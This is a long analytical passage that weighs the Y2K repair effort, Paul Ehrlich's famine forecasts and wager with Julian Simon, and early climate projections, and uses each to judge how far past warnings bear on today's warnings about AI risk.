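Nobody knows how much the world spent preparing for Y2K. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected several estimates. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under UN auspices, gave another.

| Estimate by | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
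| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | |
| Gartner Group, consultants | $150–225 billion | |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | $500 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | | $200 billion, private sector only |

These estimators had no common method. Many organisations multiplied their lines of code by a price, often a dollar a line, but the price of repair fell from $1 or $2 a line in 1996 to a few cents as automated tools improved. Some of the money also went on computers that firms would have bought a little later anyway. The US federal government's bill, $8.34 billion, is better documented but is a small part of the total.

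The Senate committee also listed failures from dozens of countries, though it could not verify each one. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Some shops charged customers' cards twice because they hadn't installed a free update. Thomas adds a New York video shop that billed a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to have been rented for 100 years. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

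Thomas also reports 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. That figure is uncertain because he took it from a news page that is no longer online. The committee's list for the same countries is mostly faults in monitoring and other non-safety systems, although one Ukrainian failure cut power generation by 45%.

The most harmful failure he describes happened in Britain. A pathology program used in nine hospitals had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

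Other failures surely went unreported. Thirty-two countries, among them Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had covered some in those countries. Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk. He had pressed for the preparations, so he had a motive to believe this, but firms do have little reason to publicize a fault they have already fixed.

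### The people who did little

The economist John Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He accepts that a few systems needed repair in advance. For the rest, he would have chosen "fix on failure", waiting for a program to go wrong and then fixing it, as people do with other bugs.

His main evidence is Italy. The Italian body responsible for Y2K first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. That November a quasi-official British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy was fine, and Eastern European countries that had almost ignored the problem were fine too. In countries like Australia, the schools and small businesses that had done nothing were also fine.

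However, International Data Corporation put Italy's Y2K spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, against $34 billion in the United States. The Cooperation Center divided such figures by the number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for the number of digital systems, and got $97 a line for Italy and $195 for the United States. The Critic's contrast between spending millions and spending nothing is therefore wrong for Italy, the sceptics' favourite case. Quiggin still has a point, because Italy got about the same result at half the American rate, and Bulgaria spent only $2 a line. Telephone lines are also a poor guide to how far a country's offices and factories ran on old software.

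Defenders of the Y2K repairs attribute the good results abroad to work done elsewhere. Suppliers corrected products that Italians also used, and multinational companies repaired their foreign plants. Late starters got better tools for less money. Some countries set their clocks back or kept extra staff to run systems manually.

Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the official story. If safety required checking vast numbers of devices, Italy could not have relied on checks done in other countries. According to the Cooperation Center, early testers had found serious risks in only a small number of situations, so countries that started late knew where to look. That is a fair answer, but it also means that most of the early searching found nothing serious. Quiggin then asks why Australia didn't copy Italy, and nobody seems to have given him a good answer.

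Comparing countries can show whether one country would have lost much by spending less on Y2K preparations while others spent a lot, but not what would have happened if everyone had waited. An unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated school may never catch measles, but that isn't evidence against the vaccine.

The small firms are a better test, because they shared a country and often suppliers with the firms that spent heavily. Surveys before the new year found that over 70% of American companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had barely noticed. Quiggin concludes that small businesses were fixing systems only when they failed, and that this worked well enough. He is probably right, but the result doesn't carry over to large systems, because a bank can't handle its payments on paper for a week the way a school can keep a paper register.

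He also had an argument he could make before the event. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as organisations entered their 2000 financial year. No critical system was known to have failed by then, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is a strong argument against mass breakdown, because if 100 critical failures had been due in 2000, about 54 should have turned up in 1999. It is a weaker argument against a handful of failures. If two had been due in 2000, only about one would have been expected in 1999, and there would have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Many of the systems that got through 1999 had also already been repaired, so the lack of failures was not evidence that the repairs had been unnecessary.

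### The faults people found

Thomas ran Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years, so he saw the problem closely but also had a stake in whether the danger was real. He relies less on how little went wrong on the night than on faults found beforehand. In 1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler ran the same test at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, and the security system locked so that no one could enter or leave. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire.

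These cases show that the fault was real in important places, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm it would have done. A reactor that shuts itself down when something goes wrong is behaving safely, and Chrysler would have found a way to open its doors. To claim that fixing the fault averted harm, one has to know how long the failure would have lasted and what it would have cost.

The committee's own figures support the sceptics on embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Checking a device in advance is worthwhile only if a failure would cost more than the checks needed to find one faulty device. That takes 50 checks at a failure rate of 2%, about 250 at Kraft's rate, and 100,000 at 0.001%. A reactor might justify that many checks, but a fax machine wouldn't. The alarm about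 embedded chips was mostly false, though people learned this only by testing a great many of them.

Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure, and the British screening program kept producing plausible results. Date faults in medical, benefit and accounting software could all go unnoticed in the same way, which is a reason to repair them early even if each one is easy to fix.

### Telling an averted harm from a false alarm

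To evaluate the warning properly, engineers could have run copies of the unrepaired systems with their clocks set past midnight on 31 December 1999, and recorded which ones stopped, which corrupted their data, and how long each took to fix. If nearly all had kept running or needed only an hour's work, the warning would have been a false alarm. If the tests had shown pension payments stopping for weeks, the repairs would have prevented harm. Firms did run many such tests, but they ran them to find faults and mostly kept the results private.

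Another method would have been to compare organisations that used the same software for the same work, where one had repaired it and the other hadn't. This only works if the second organisation didn't get the repair in a routine supplier update. Neither kind of study seems to exist on any scale. Quiggin complains that Australia's report on a programme with an official cost of A$12 billion was 17 pages long and didn't attempt to weigh costs against benefits.

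He has a good explanation for the lack of interest. A manager who skipped the repairs and suffered a breakdown would be blamed, and in the United States probably sued. A manager who spent too much would not be sued for it, and could always say the spending had prevented a breakdown.

Quiggin and Thomas disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, a blog post for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin still calls himself vindicated, but in the comments he agrees that the work was a success for big organisations whose essential systems needed correct dates. He objects to the rest, such as the advice to his own organisation to check that its microwave ovens were compliant. Thomas concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. The evidence supports both of them on these points. The fault would have done real damage to large payment and record systems, and much of the checking elsewhere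 was waste. Nobody can say how much of the hundreds of billions spent was wasted.

### Carrying Y2K over to AI

The Critic uses Y2K as proof that warnings about computers are hype. Y2K supports that view of the prediction that civilisation would collapse, but not of the warning that unrepaired software would fail. The people doing the repairs had also stopped predicting disaster well before 2000. In October 1998 a governor of the US Federal Reserve was already cautiously optimistic, and from September 1999 the Cooperation Center forecast few serious disruptions, if any. These projections assumed the repair work would continue, and they proved correct.

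The Center concluded that people close to a system had predicted what would happen to it better than outside pundits. This counts against using Y2K to dismiss AI risk researchers, since some of the gravest warnings about AI come from people who build the models.

The case also looks easier in hindsight than it was. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) recalls that self-described global warming sceptics mostly went along with the crowd before 2000, then began citing Y2K as an example of needless panic as soon as the date had passed. Quiggin deserves more credit than someone who picks the example afterwards, because he called for fix on failure in 1999, when events could still have proved him wrong.

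His point about blame does apply to AI. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, the people who asked for restrictions can credit the restrictions, just as the Y2K managers credited their budgets. AI risk researchers who want to avoid this should say beforehand what result would show that a safeguard was unnecessary.

Others take Y2K as proof that early work can succeed. The Cooperation Center hoped it showed how to tackle other hard global problems, and Thomas calls the repair effort a major success that people should learn from. But Y2K had a fault that any competent programmer could explain, a fixed date and a known repair, and engineers could trigger the failure early by setting a clock forward. None of this is true of superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether the danger is real and when it would arrive, and according to Hubinger nobody has a plan for solving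 it. Y2K is good evidence that people can finish an enormous, tedious job on time once they know what the job is, but much weaker evidence that money and urgency will solve an open research problem.

Countries that began Y2K repairs late paid less per line of code than the earliest starters and had similar results. Waiting was cheap because others had gone first and most failures could be fixed the same week. Neither would help with a loss of control over AI that nobody could reverse. Y2K is a closer guide to smaller AI failures. Loeb says it can't show whether AI will end the world, and suggests looking instead at the AI that companies are building into banking, telecommunications and energy. The two-digit year also began as a sensible way to economize, and the chance to fix it cheaply had gone by the time politicians took an interest in the late 1990s.

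## The Population Bomb: a forecast that failed

In spring 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old scares about new technology, compared Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. *TIME* had published Yudkowsky's article on AI that same week. The newsletter's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) begins with the sentence "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Ehrlich said this in a 1970 television broadcast, according to RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026), though a reader might have taken the line for Yudkowsky's.

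Pessimists Archive calls both Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists who are too invested in their positions to question them, and predicts that Yudkowsky will never name a date after which he would admit he was wrong. Its most serious charge is that the governments of India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, which led to forced sterilisation and the one-child policy. If that is right, false alarms can do terrible harm, and "better safe than sorry" is a poor defence of them.

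Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and people still compare AI risk researchers to him. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (Issues & Insights, 2026) printed his warning above a 1970 quotation from Ehrlich about mass starvation.

### What Ehrlich forecast

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. In the original prologue, quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The revised edition of 1971 extended the famines to "the 1970s and 1980s". In its first chapter, Ehrlich forecast that at least ten million people, most of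 them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

Elsewhere, Ehrlich claimed that 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving during the next ten years, at least ten times the book's minimum. Issues & Insights dates this claim to 1970, while The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* dates it to 1968.

Some of the wildest items on the critics' lists are scenarios. The Free Press reports that Ehrlich warned of American life expectancy falling to 42 years by 1980 because of pesticides. The number comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 magazine piece that Ehrlich wrote as a fictional history of the future, and officials in the story make the prediction. Ehrlich chose the number and wanted it to frighten people, but it isn't a forecast like the book's prologue. In the book, he also calculates that if the population kept doubling every 35 years, there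 would be 60 million billion people in about 900 years, perhaps living in a 2,000-storey building that covered the planet. He calls the assumption absurd and uses it to show that growth has to stop at some point.

Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* quotes Ehrlich as writing that England "will not exist in the year 2000". RealClearMarkets reports that he offered to "take even money" on it, which implies a probability of 50%. Those odds were silly, but a forecaster who gives even odds isn't claiming to know what will happen.

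Ehrlich's underlying concern was more general and had no date. He thought rich countries were overpopulated too, because they used far more than their share of the world's minerals and energy and produced more waste than their environments could absorb. The absence of famine in the 1970s refutes the prologue, which gives dates and no probabilities, but it doesn't refute this concern.

### What happened instead

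The claim about the death rate is the easiest to check, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines starvation. In 1968 about 12 in every 1,000 people died. If 200 million people had starved over the 1970s, that would have added 20 million deaths a year in a world of roughly 4 billion, or 5 per 1,000, raising the death rate to around 17. The rate fell instead, and by Reason's figures it was 8 per 1,000 in 2023. A young population can have a low death rate without being especially healthy, but life expectancy, which doesn't depend on a population's age mix, also improved, from 57 years to 73.

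Famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and other places in the 1970s. Most estimates of the decade's famine deaths come to a few million, whereas Ehrlich's minimum implies 100 million. Counting the much larger number of malnourished children who died of ordinary infections wouldn't make the forecast correct, because such deaths were already common in 1968 and the forecast was that things were about to get far worse.

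Farmers now produce over a third more calories per person than in the 1960s. Reason also reports that undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% of people around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The 8.2% figure is the UN's estimate for the whole world, so the fall in developing countries was somewhat smaller, though still large.

India was Ehrlich's main example. In *The Population Bomb* he said he didn't see how the country could feed 200 million more people by 1980. Its population grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* notes that India never ran out of food. Econlib (2014) says India became self-sufficient in grain in 1974.

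Ehrlich was wrong about food, but not about population, at least in the short run. He put world growth at about 2% a year, which would take the population from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 4.4 billion in 1980, as happened. Falling birth rates were therefore not the reason the famines he predicted for the 1970s were averted. He believed that harvests in poor countries were falling a little further behind population growth each year, and dismissed the good years as temporary or local. But the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug and others had developed high-yielding wheat and rice, which Indian farmers grew with more fertiliser and irrigation. According to the Breakthrough Institute, this Green Revolution let them harvest three times as much wheat and twice as much rice from the same land.

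Birth rates matter more for the decades after that, when Ehrlich expected the famines to be much larger. He saw "no sign" that poor countries would move to smaller families, but they did. Women worldwide had about five children each in the late 1960s and have a little over two now, and the UN expects the population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

American foundations paid for much of the plant breeding partly because they feared famine, so the famine may have been partly averted, like the payment system failures that programmers prevented before 2000. Borlaug also warned that the gains would be temporary unless population growth slowed. But this supports earlier warnings rather than Ehrlich's. Down To Earth lists two bestsellers of 1948 among his forerunners, and Borlaug's wheat was already growing in India when *The Population Bomb* came out. Ehrlich had also ruled out this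 defence. He allowed that producing more food could save many lives, but only as a "stay of execution" until governments controlled population, and he said famine would come in spite of any crash programme.

### The Ehrlichs' defence

Anne Ehrlich wrote the book with her husband, and both continued to defend it. Forty years after it appeared, Paul Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that the Green Revolution had produced more food than they expected. In a 2009 article, "The Population Bomb Revisited", the couple called the scenarios a tactical error because critics kept treating them as predictions. They also thought the book had been too optimistic, since it contained little about dangers such as climate change. Late in life, in Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, he said he would change some of the book's emphasis, and that a scientist who believes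 exactly what he believed 50 years ago must work in a pretty dull area.

Their complaint about the scenarios is fair, and the remark about the Green Revolution concedes the main error. The claim that the book was too optimistic changes the subject from the famine forecast, which made the book famous, to its general concern. The journalist Dan Gardner, who interviewed Ehrlich twice at length, complained that he would not admit a single major error in his popular books of the period. Pessimists Archive says he thought he had got only the dates wrong. Even if that were true, the mistake would matter, because he used the dates to argue that there was no time left for gentler methods.

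The argument resumed in November 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to Ehrlich. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the tribute gave his most influential book one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She credits him with making predictions specific enough to check, and thinks a scientific journal should therefore have reported how they turned out. She is right about the quotation marks, because the predictions did fail.

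### The wager with Julian Simon

In 1980 Ehrlich bet on a related belief, that growing demand would make natural resources scarcer and more expensive. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies, substitutes and more efficient methods, so resources tend to get cheaper. He let Ehrlich choose the resources for the bet, and Ehrlich, with help from John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

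On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the combined real price of the metals had fallen by about 58%.

Simon had taken the bigger risk. Prices can't fall below zero, so he could win at most $1,000, but his possible losses had no limit. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* describes his side of the bet as a short sale, a trade that profits when a price falls. They think he should have bet on as many resources as possible, because with only five, bad luck in one or two could have outweighed a downward trend in the rest.

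Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, asked who would have won in other decades. Using inflation-adjusted US Geological Survey prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008, they simulated a ten-year bet from every possible starting year, 99 in all. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. With 25-year bets, he would have won 59.5%. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him. A RealClearMarkets article that calls Ehrlich wicked in its headline also describes Simon's timing as lucky, because commodity prices had soared in the 1970s and peaked in 1980.

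Kiel and colleagues conclude that it is better to be lucky than good. Their percentage is less firm than it looks, because bets that start in 1950 and 1951 share nine of their ten years, so 109 years of prices contain only about ten separate decades. They cite an earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, who found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, and also a single bet over the whole century. The two results are compatible, because a price can rise on average across decades and still fall overall. If it goes up by 50% in one decade and down by 40% in the next, the average change is a gain of 5%, but the price ends up 10% lower. The series also stops during a commodity boom, and 1998 to 2008 was the best decade for Ehrlich's side.

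So Simon's win is weak evidence about scarcity. Suppose he had a 60% chance of winning in any given decade if his theory was right, and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's was. Someone undecided between the two theories should then be only 60% confident in Simon's after he won. The prices of tungsten and tin are also very weak evidence about whether India could feed itself. The famine forecast had already failed when the two men made their bet, so the bet isn't needed to show this.

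Bet On It's *Truth Serum* recalls that in 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he refused them all. Simon said they weren't really about human well-being, and compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is then offered a bet on the condition of the track. Critics thought he had lost his nerve. But the environment can deteriorate while people live longer and eat better, and in that case each man could have won the bets he preferred.

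### Sterilisation in India, one child in China

Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975, and from 1976 to 1977 her government sterilised more than 8 million people. Demsas writes that officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories, says officials did the same with food aid and housing, and some people had no choice at all. The campaign didn't slow India's population growth, and the Breakthrough Institute reports that it left a lasting stigma on family planning.

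Ehrlich had recommended compulsory sterilisation for India and called it "coercion in a good cause", according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*. According to Demsas, he wanted the United States to pressure the Indian government into adopting it and to send helicopters and surgical instruments. In *How to Be a Survivor* (1971), he urged governments to make it a crime to have more than two children.

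It is much harder to show that India did it because of Ehrlich. The country had run a national family planning programme since 1952, sixteen years before his book, and Indian officials had already discussed compulsory sterilisation when he endorsed it. The historian Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) describes population control as the work of a movement that was decades old by then and included American foundations, UN agencies, aid donors and, crucially, officials in the poor countries themselves. In that history Ehrlich looks like a late and very vocal publicist. If he had never written about population, Indira Gandhi's government would probably still have had the clinics, the targets and the foreign money.

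Ehrlich's link to China's one-child policy is weaker still. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the 1980 policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist. In her 2008 book *Just One Child*, she describes how Song, on a trip to Europe in the late 1970s, came across population models in the tradition of the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. That 1972 report used a computer model to warn of economic collapse as resources ran out. Using mathematics he knew from missile guidance, Song modeled China's population and concluded that the country needed a limit of one child per couple. Ehrlich had enthusiastically endorsed the Club of Rome's report, but he didn't write it, and Song didn't need his work to reach that conclusion. Chinese officials had also been pressing couples hard to have fewer children since the early 1970s, and the birth rate had dropped steeply before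 the policy began.

Pessimists Archive therefore overstates Ehrlich's role when it says that the two governments adopted his ideas. He did, however, help make coercion sound reasonable to Americans, whose government and foundations paid for population programmes abroad. The Conversation reports that *The Population Bomb* sold more than 2 million copies, that Ehrlich appeared over 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, and that he was the first president of the campaign group Zero Population Growth. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) also concludes that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Nobody seems to have measured how much it influenced them, which would take evidence that a particular donor or minister acted differently because of him.

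Greenhalgh's account should worry AI risk researchers more than the story about Ehrlich. Song's influence came from scientific prestige and access to China's leaders rather than from a bestseller and celebrity. Those leaders accepted his model's output as the answer to how hundreds of millions of families should live.

### How far the likeness goes

Yudkowsky does resemble Ehrlich in some ways. Both told a mass audience with great confidence that disaster was near, and both asked for measures that most people find extreme. Ehrlich wanted compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Besides the airstrikes on rogue data centres, Yudkowsky wants governments to track every sale of the chips that train AI systems. These demands show that neither man was the fatalist that Pessimists Archive describes. Both base much of their case for force on the shortage of time, so it is reasonable to ask anyone who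 makes that argument which date, if it passed without disaster, would weaken it. Yudkowsky's own dated statements are part of the forecasting record of AI risk researchers, which is separate from Ehrlich's.

Ehrlich, who studied butterflies, was forecasting outside his own field, and plant breeders knew things about wheat that he didn't. Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger and Coxon have worked on the technology they warn about. That doesn't make them experts on how a technology might kill everyone, but they are less likely than Ehrlich was to miss a breakthrough already under way in the relevant laboratories.

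Ehrlich had decades of figures on births and harvests, and he was still certain and wrong. Nobody has such figures for superintelligence, so a forecaster who is nearly sure that it will kill everyone has even less excuse for certainty than he had. The same is true of Pessimists Archive when it promises that history will prove Yudkowsky "just as wrong". Its better argument is about the technology, and Ehrlich's record doesn't help settle it. Yudkowsky compares fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against a powerful computer. Pessimists Archive answers that chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that a program can play against itself millions of times. One reader replied that this explains why computers mastered chess decades ago but doesn't show that they can't master messier things with more research.

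Food shortages also tend to partly correct themselves. When food is scarce, its price rises, farmers plant more, and governments pay for better seed. A country that has a bad harvest can try again the next year. Technical progress kept Ehrlich's forecast from coming true, but in the case of AI, technical progress is what people fear. The equivalent of Borlaug's wheat would be a reliable way to align a superintelligence, and people would need it before they built one.

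Sterilisation fell on poor people who had no say, and most of them could not undo it, whereas a limit on training the largest AI models would fall first on a few rich companies, and a government could repeal it. Pessimists Archive replies that even a six-month pause would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs might have saved. Those deaths would be a real and irreversible harm, but their number depends on how many drugs a pause would delay and for how long, which Pessimists Archive doesn't estimate. The airstrikes are much closer to what Ehrlich wanted for India. They would use force, because of a forecast, against people who had not agreed to it, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. A 10% chance of catastrophe might justify licensing a few dozen data centres, but bombing one would require far better evidence than Ehrlich had, or than anyone now has about AI.

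## Climate forecasts: which missed and which held

Critics of AI risk researchers also cite a more recent precedent than Ehrlich's famines. In 2026 The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* described warnings about AI as "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line". According to the newsletter, Americans have heard predictions of an ice-free Arctic, drowned coastal cities and hundreds of millions of climate refugees for decades, and when the dates passed, the alarmists set new ones and kept demanding more government control.

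Some people who warned about climate change have also warned about AI. Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* brought global warming to a wide readership, signed the 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is a reason to check McKibben's record before taking his word on AI, but not to doubt Geoffrey Hinton or Evan Hubinger.

The Dossier, a newsletter, proposes to test the AI warnings on jobs. A report from Senator Bernie Sanders's committee said in October 2025 that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The Dossier replies that the Yale Budget Lab has found no disruption across the economy so far. That finding is a good reply to anyone who says the losses have already happened, but it can't refute a ten-year forecast in its first year.

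The newsletter doesn't say who made the climate forecasts or when. For names and dates, critics often use *Wrong Again*, a list by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against environmental regulation. The list has 29 entries from 1967 to 2014, most of them newspaper headlines. Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled it (Washington Times, 2019) and took many of the clippings from the blogger Tony Heller. Three of the earliest entries, about famine, rationing and everyone vanishing in blue steam, are forecasts by Ehrlich. Seven entries are about global cooling, five about Arctic ice and three about places going under water.

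### What a climate projection claims

In 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. That year his team published projections of the warming under three scenarios, which were assumptions about what people would do. All three projections came from the same climate model. Scenario A assumed that emissions would grow fast, Scenario C assumed that governments would cut them more drastically than most people imagined, and Scenario B lay in between. The team came closest to a prediction when it called B "perhaps the most plausible".

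Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found that Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Part of the reason is that forcing, the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the climate, grew 27% faster in the scenario than it really did. This was mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and more halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Governments had responded to warnings about the ozone layer by phasing out CFCs, which helped make the warming forecast look exaggerated.

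This explains only part of the error. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed about 21% too much for a given amount of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues nevertheless count the model as consistent with observations because a gap that size is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

They applied the same test to 17 projections. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from early reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. They compared each projection with the warming in five temperature records, from its year of publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

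Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

Modellers can't know future emissions, so Hausfather and colleagues then compared the warming per unit of forcing, multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If forcing really rose by 1 watt per square metre and the temperature by 0.5 °C, the result would be 1.85 °C for a doubling. A modeller who had assumed 2 watts and projected 1 °C would have overestimated the warming by a factor of two, but would also get 1.85 °C for a doubling and so count as consistent. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

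Both counts are fair, but they measure different things. The unadjusted count measures how well the projections predicted actual warming, which would have mattered to a city planner in 1988 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be. The adjusted count is the better test of whether climate scientists understand how the planet responds to greenhouse gases.

The adjustment also helped less than the two counts suggest. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that the temperature won't change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. Several models from the 1970s had got the temperature about right because two errors cancelled out. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made the projected warming too large for a given forcing, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide,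 which made the forcing too small. The adjustment corrected only the second error, so these models then projected too much warming.

The 17 projections also aren't independent of one another, since Hansen's groups supplied five of them. Over short periods, the uncertainty is wide enough that a mediocre projection can pass. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, directs the NASA institute where Hansen built his models. The team published its code and data, though, so a critic can rerun the comparison. Projecting warming in 1970 was also riskier than it seems now, because the world appeared to have been cooling for decades.

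In 2019, Schmidt wrote on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, that the surface is warming at "pretty much" the rate that past models projected, which is a reasonable description of the average. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, however, lists "Climate Model Failure" from 1995 to the present and cites its own website as the source. Critics have a stronger case several kilometres above the tropics, where models show more warming than satellites and weather balloons have measured, as the IPCC acknowledged in 2021. Forecasts can also miss single years. In 2024, Schmidt wrote in *Nature* that no year had confounded climate scientists' predictions more than 2023, which was much hotter than they had expected.

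### The ice age of the 1970s

One of the three projections that still failed after the adjustment came from a 1971 paper by S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, which is also the closest thing to a research finding behind the ice age scare. They calculated that if the amount of fine particles in the air quadrupled, which they said nobody could rule out, the particles might block enough sunlight to trigger an ice age. Other scientists soon found that the paper overstated the cooling from particles and understated the warming from carbon dioxide, and Schneider helped correct the errors.

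The paper attracted attention because average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, mostly in the northern hemisphere. Geologists had also worked out that slow changes in the earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages, and they expected another one within several thousand years if people didn't warm the planet first. Journalists combined these findings into more urgent stories. *Newsweek* published "The Cooling World" in 1975, but none of the four scientists it named offered a forecast. *Science Digest* told readers in 1973 to brace themselves for another ice age, but explained that it could be two centuries or 2,000 years away.

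In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 on how the climate might change over the following decades or century. They sorted 71 papers and counted how often other scientists had cited them by 1983.

| Papers pointing to | Number | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neither, or undecided | 20 | 424 |
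| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Sorting the papers took judgment, since few predicted a temperature for a particular year. A paper that only estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide counted as a warming paper. But even if every undecided paper had favoured cooling, warming papers would still have outnumbered cooling papers 44 to 27. The US National Defense University surveyed 24 leading climatologists after the bitter American winter of 1976–77, and they also tended to expect slight warming.

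Careless quotation also contributed to the myth. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 National Science Board report as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end and leading into the next glacial age. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, in which the board said that human interference might already have changed the pattern. Senator James Inhofe then repeated the shortened version in the Senate.

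The failed ice age forecast came from some journalists, popular authors and a few scientists, of whom Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin was the most prominent. Climate scientists as a group didn't make it. One of the Institute's seven cooling entries can't have failed yet, because it gives the date as 2070.

### Al Gore and the Arctic ice

On 14 December 2009 Al Gore, the former US vice-president, told the UN climate conference in Copenhagen that some models suggested a 75% chance of the north polar ice cap being "completely ice-free" in some summer months within five to seven years. His office later said he had meant *nearly* ice-free, according to a wire report in the Red Deer Advocate. Five days before the speech, he had said on American television that 40% of the ice cap had gone and the rest would "go completely within the next decade", without mentioning summer, according to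 FactCheck.org's *Palin vs. Gore Climate Showdown* (2009).

Gore was relying on Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Maslowski had projected in 2007 that Arctic summers might be nearly ice-free as early as 2013, and had since moved the date to 2020. But he disowned Gore's 75% figure, saying in NZ Herald's *Scientists stunned after ex-Vice-President says Arctic could be ice-free in five years* that he would never try to estimate a likelihood so exactly. Gore's office replied that Maslowski had given him the number as a rough guess in conversation. Westword's *Who do you believe about vanishing Arctic ice* places that conversation several years earlier. National Review's *Planet Gore*, a blog that existed to criticise him, reported that a Danish climate centre had published Maslowski's projection less than two weeks before the speech. Gore therefore had a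 source for the date, but he presented the 75%, a guess from an old conversation, as a new result.

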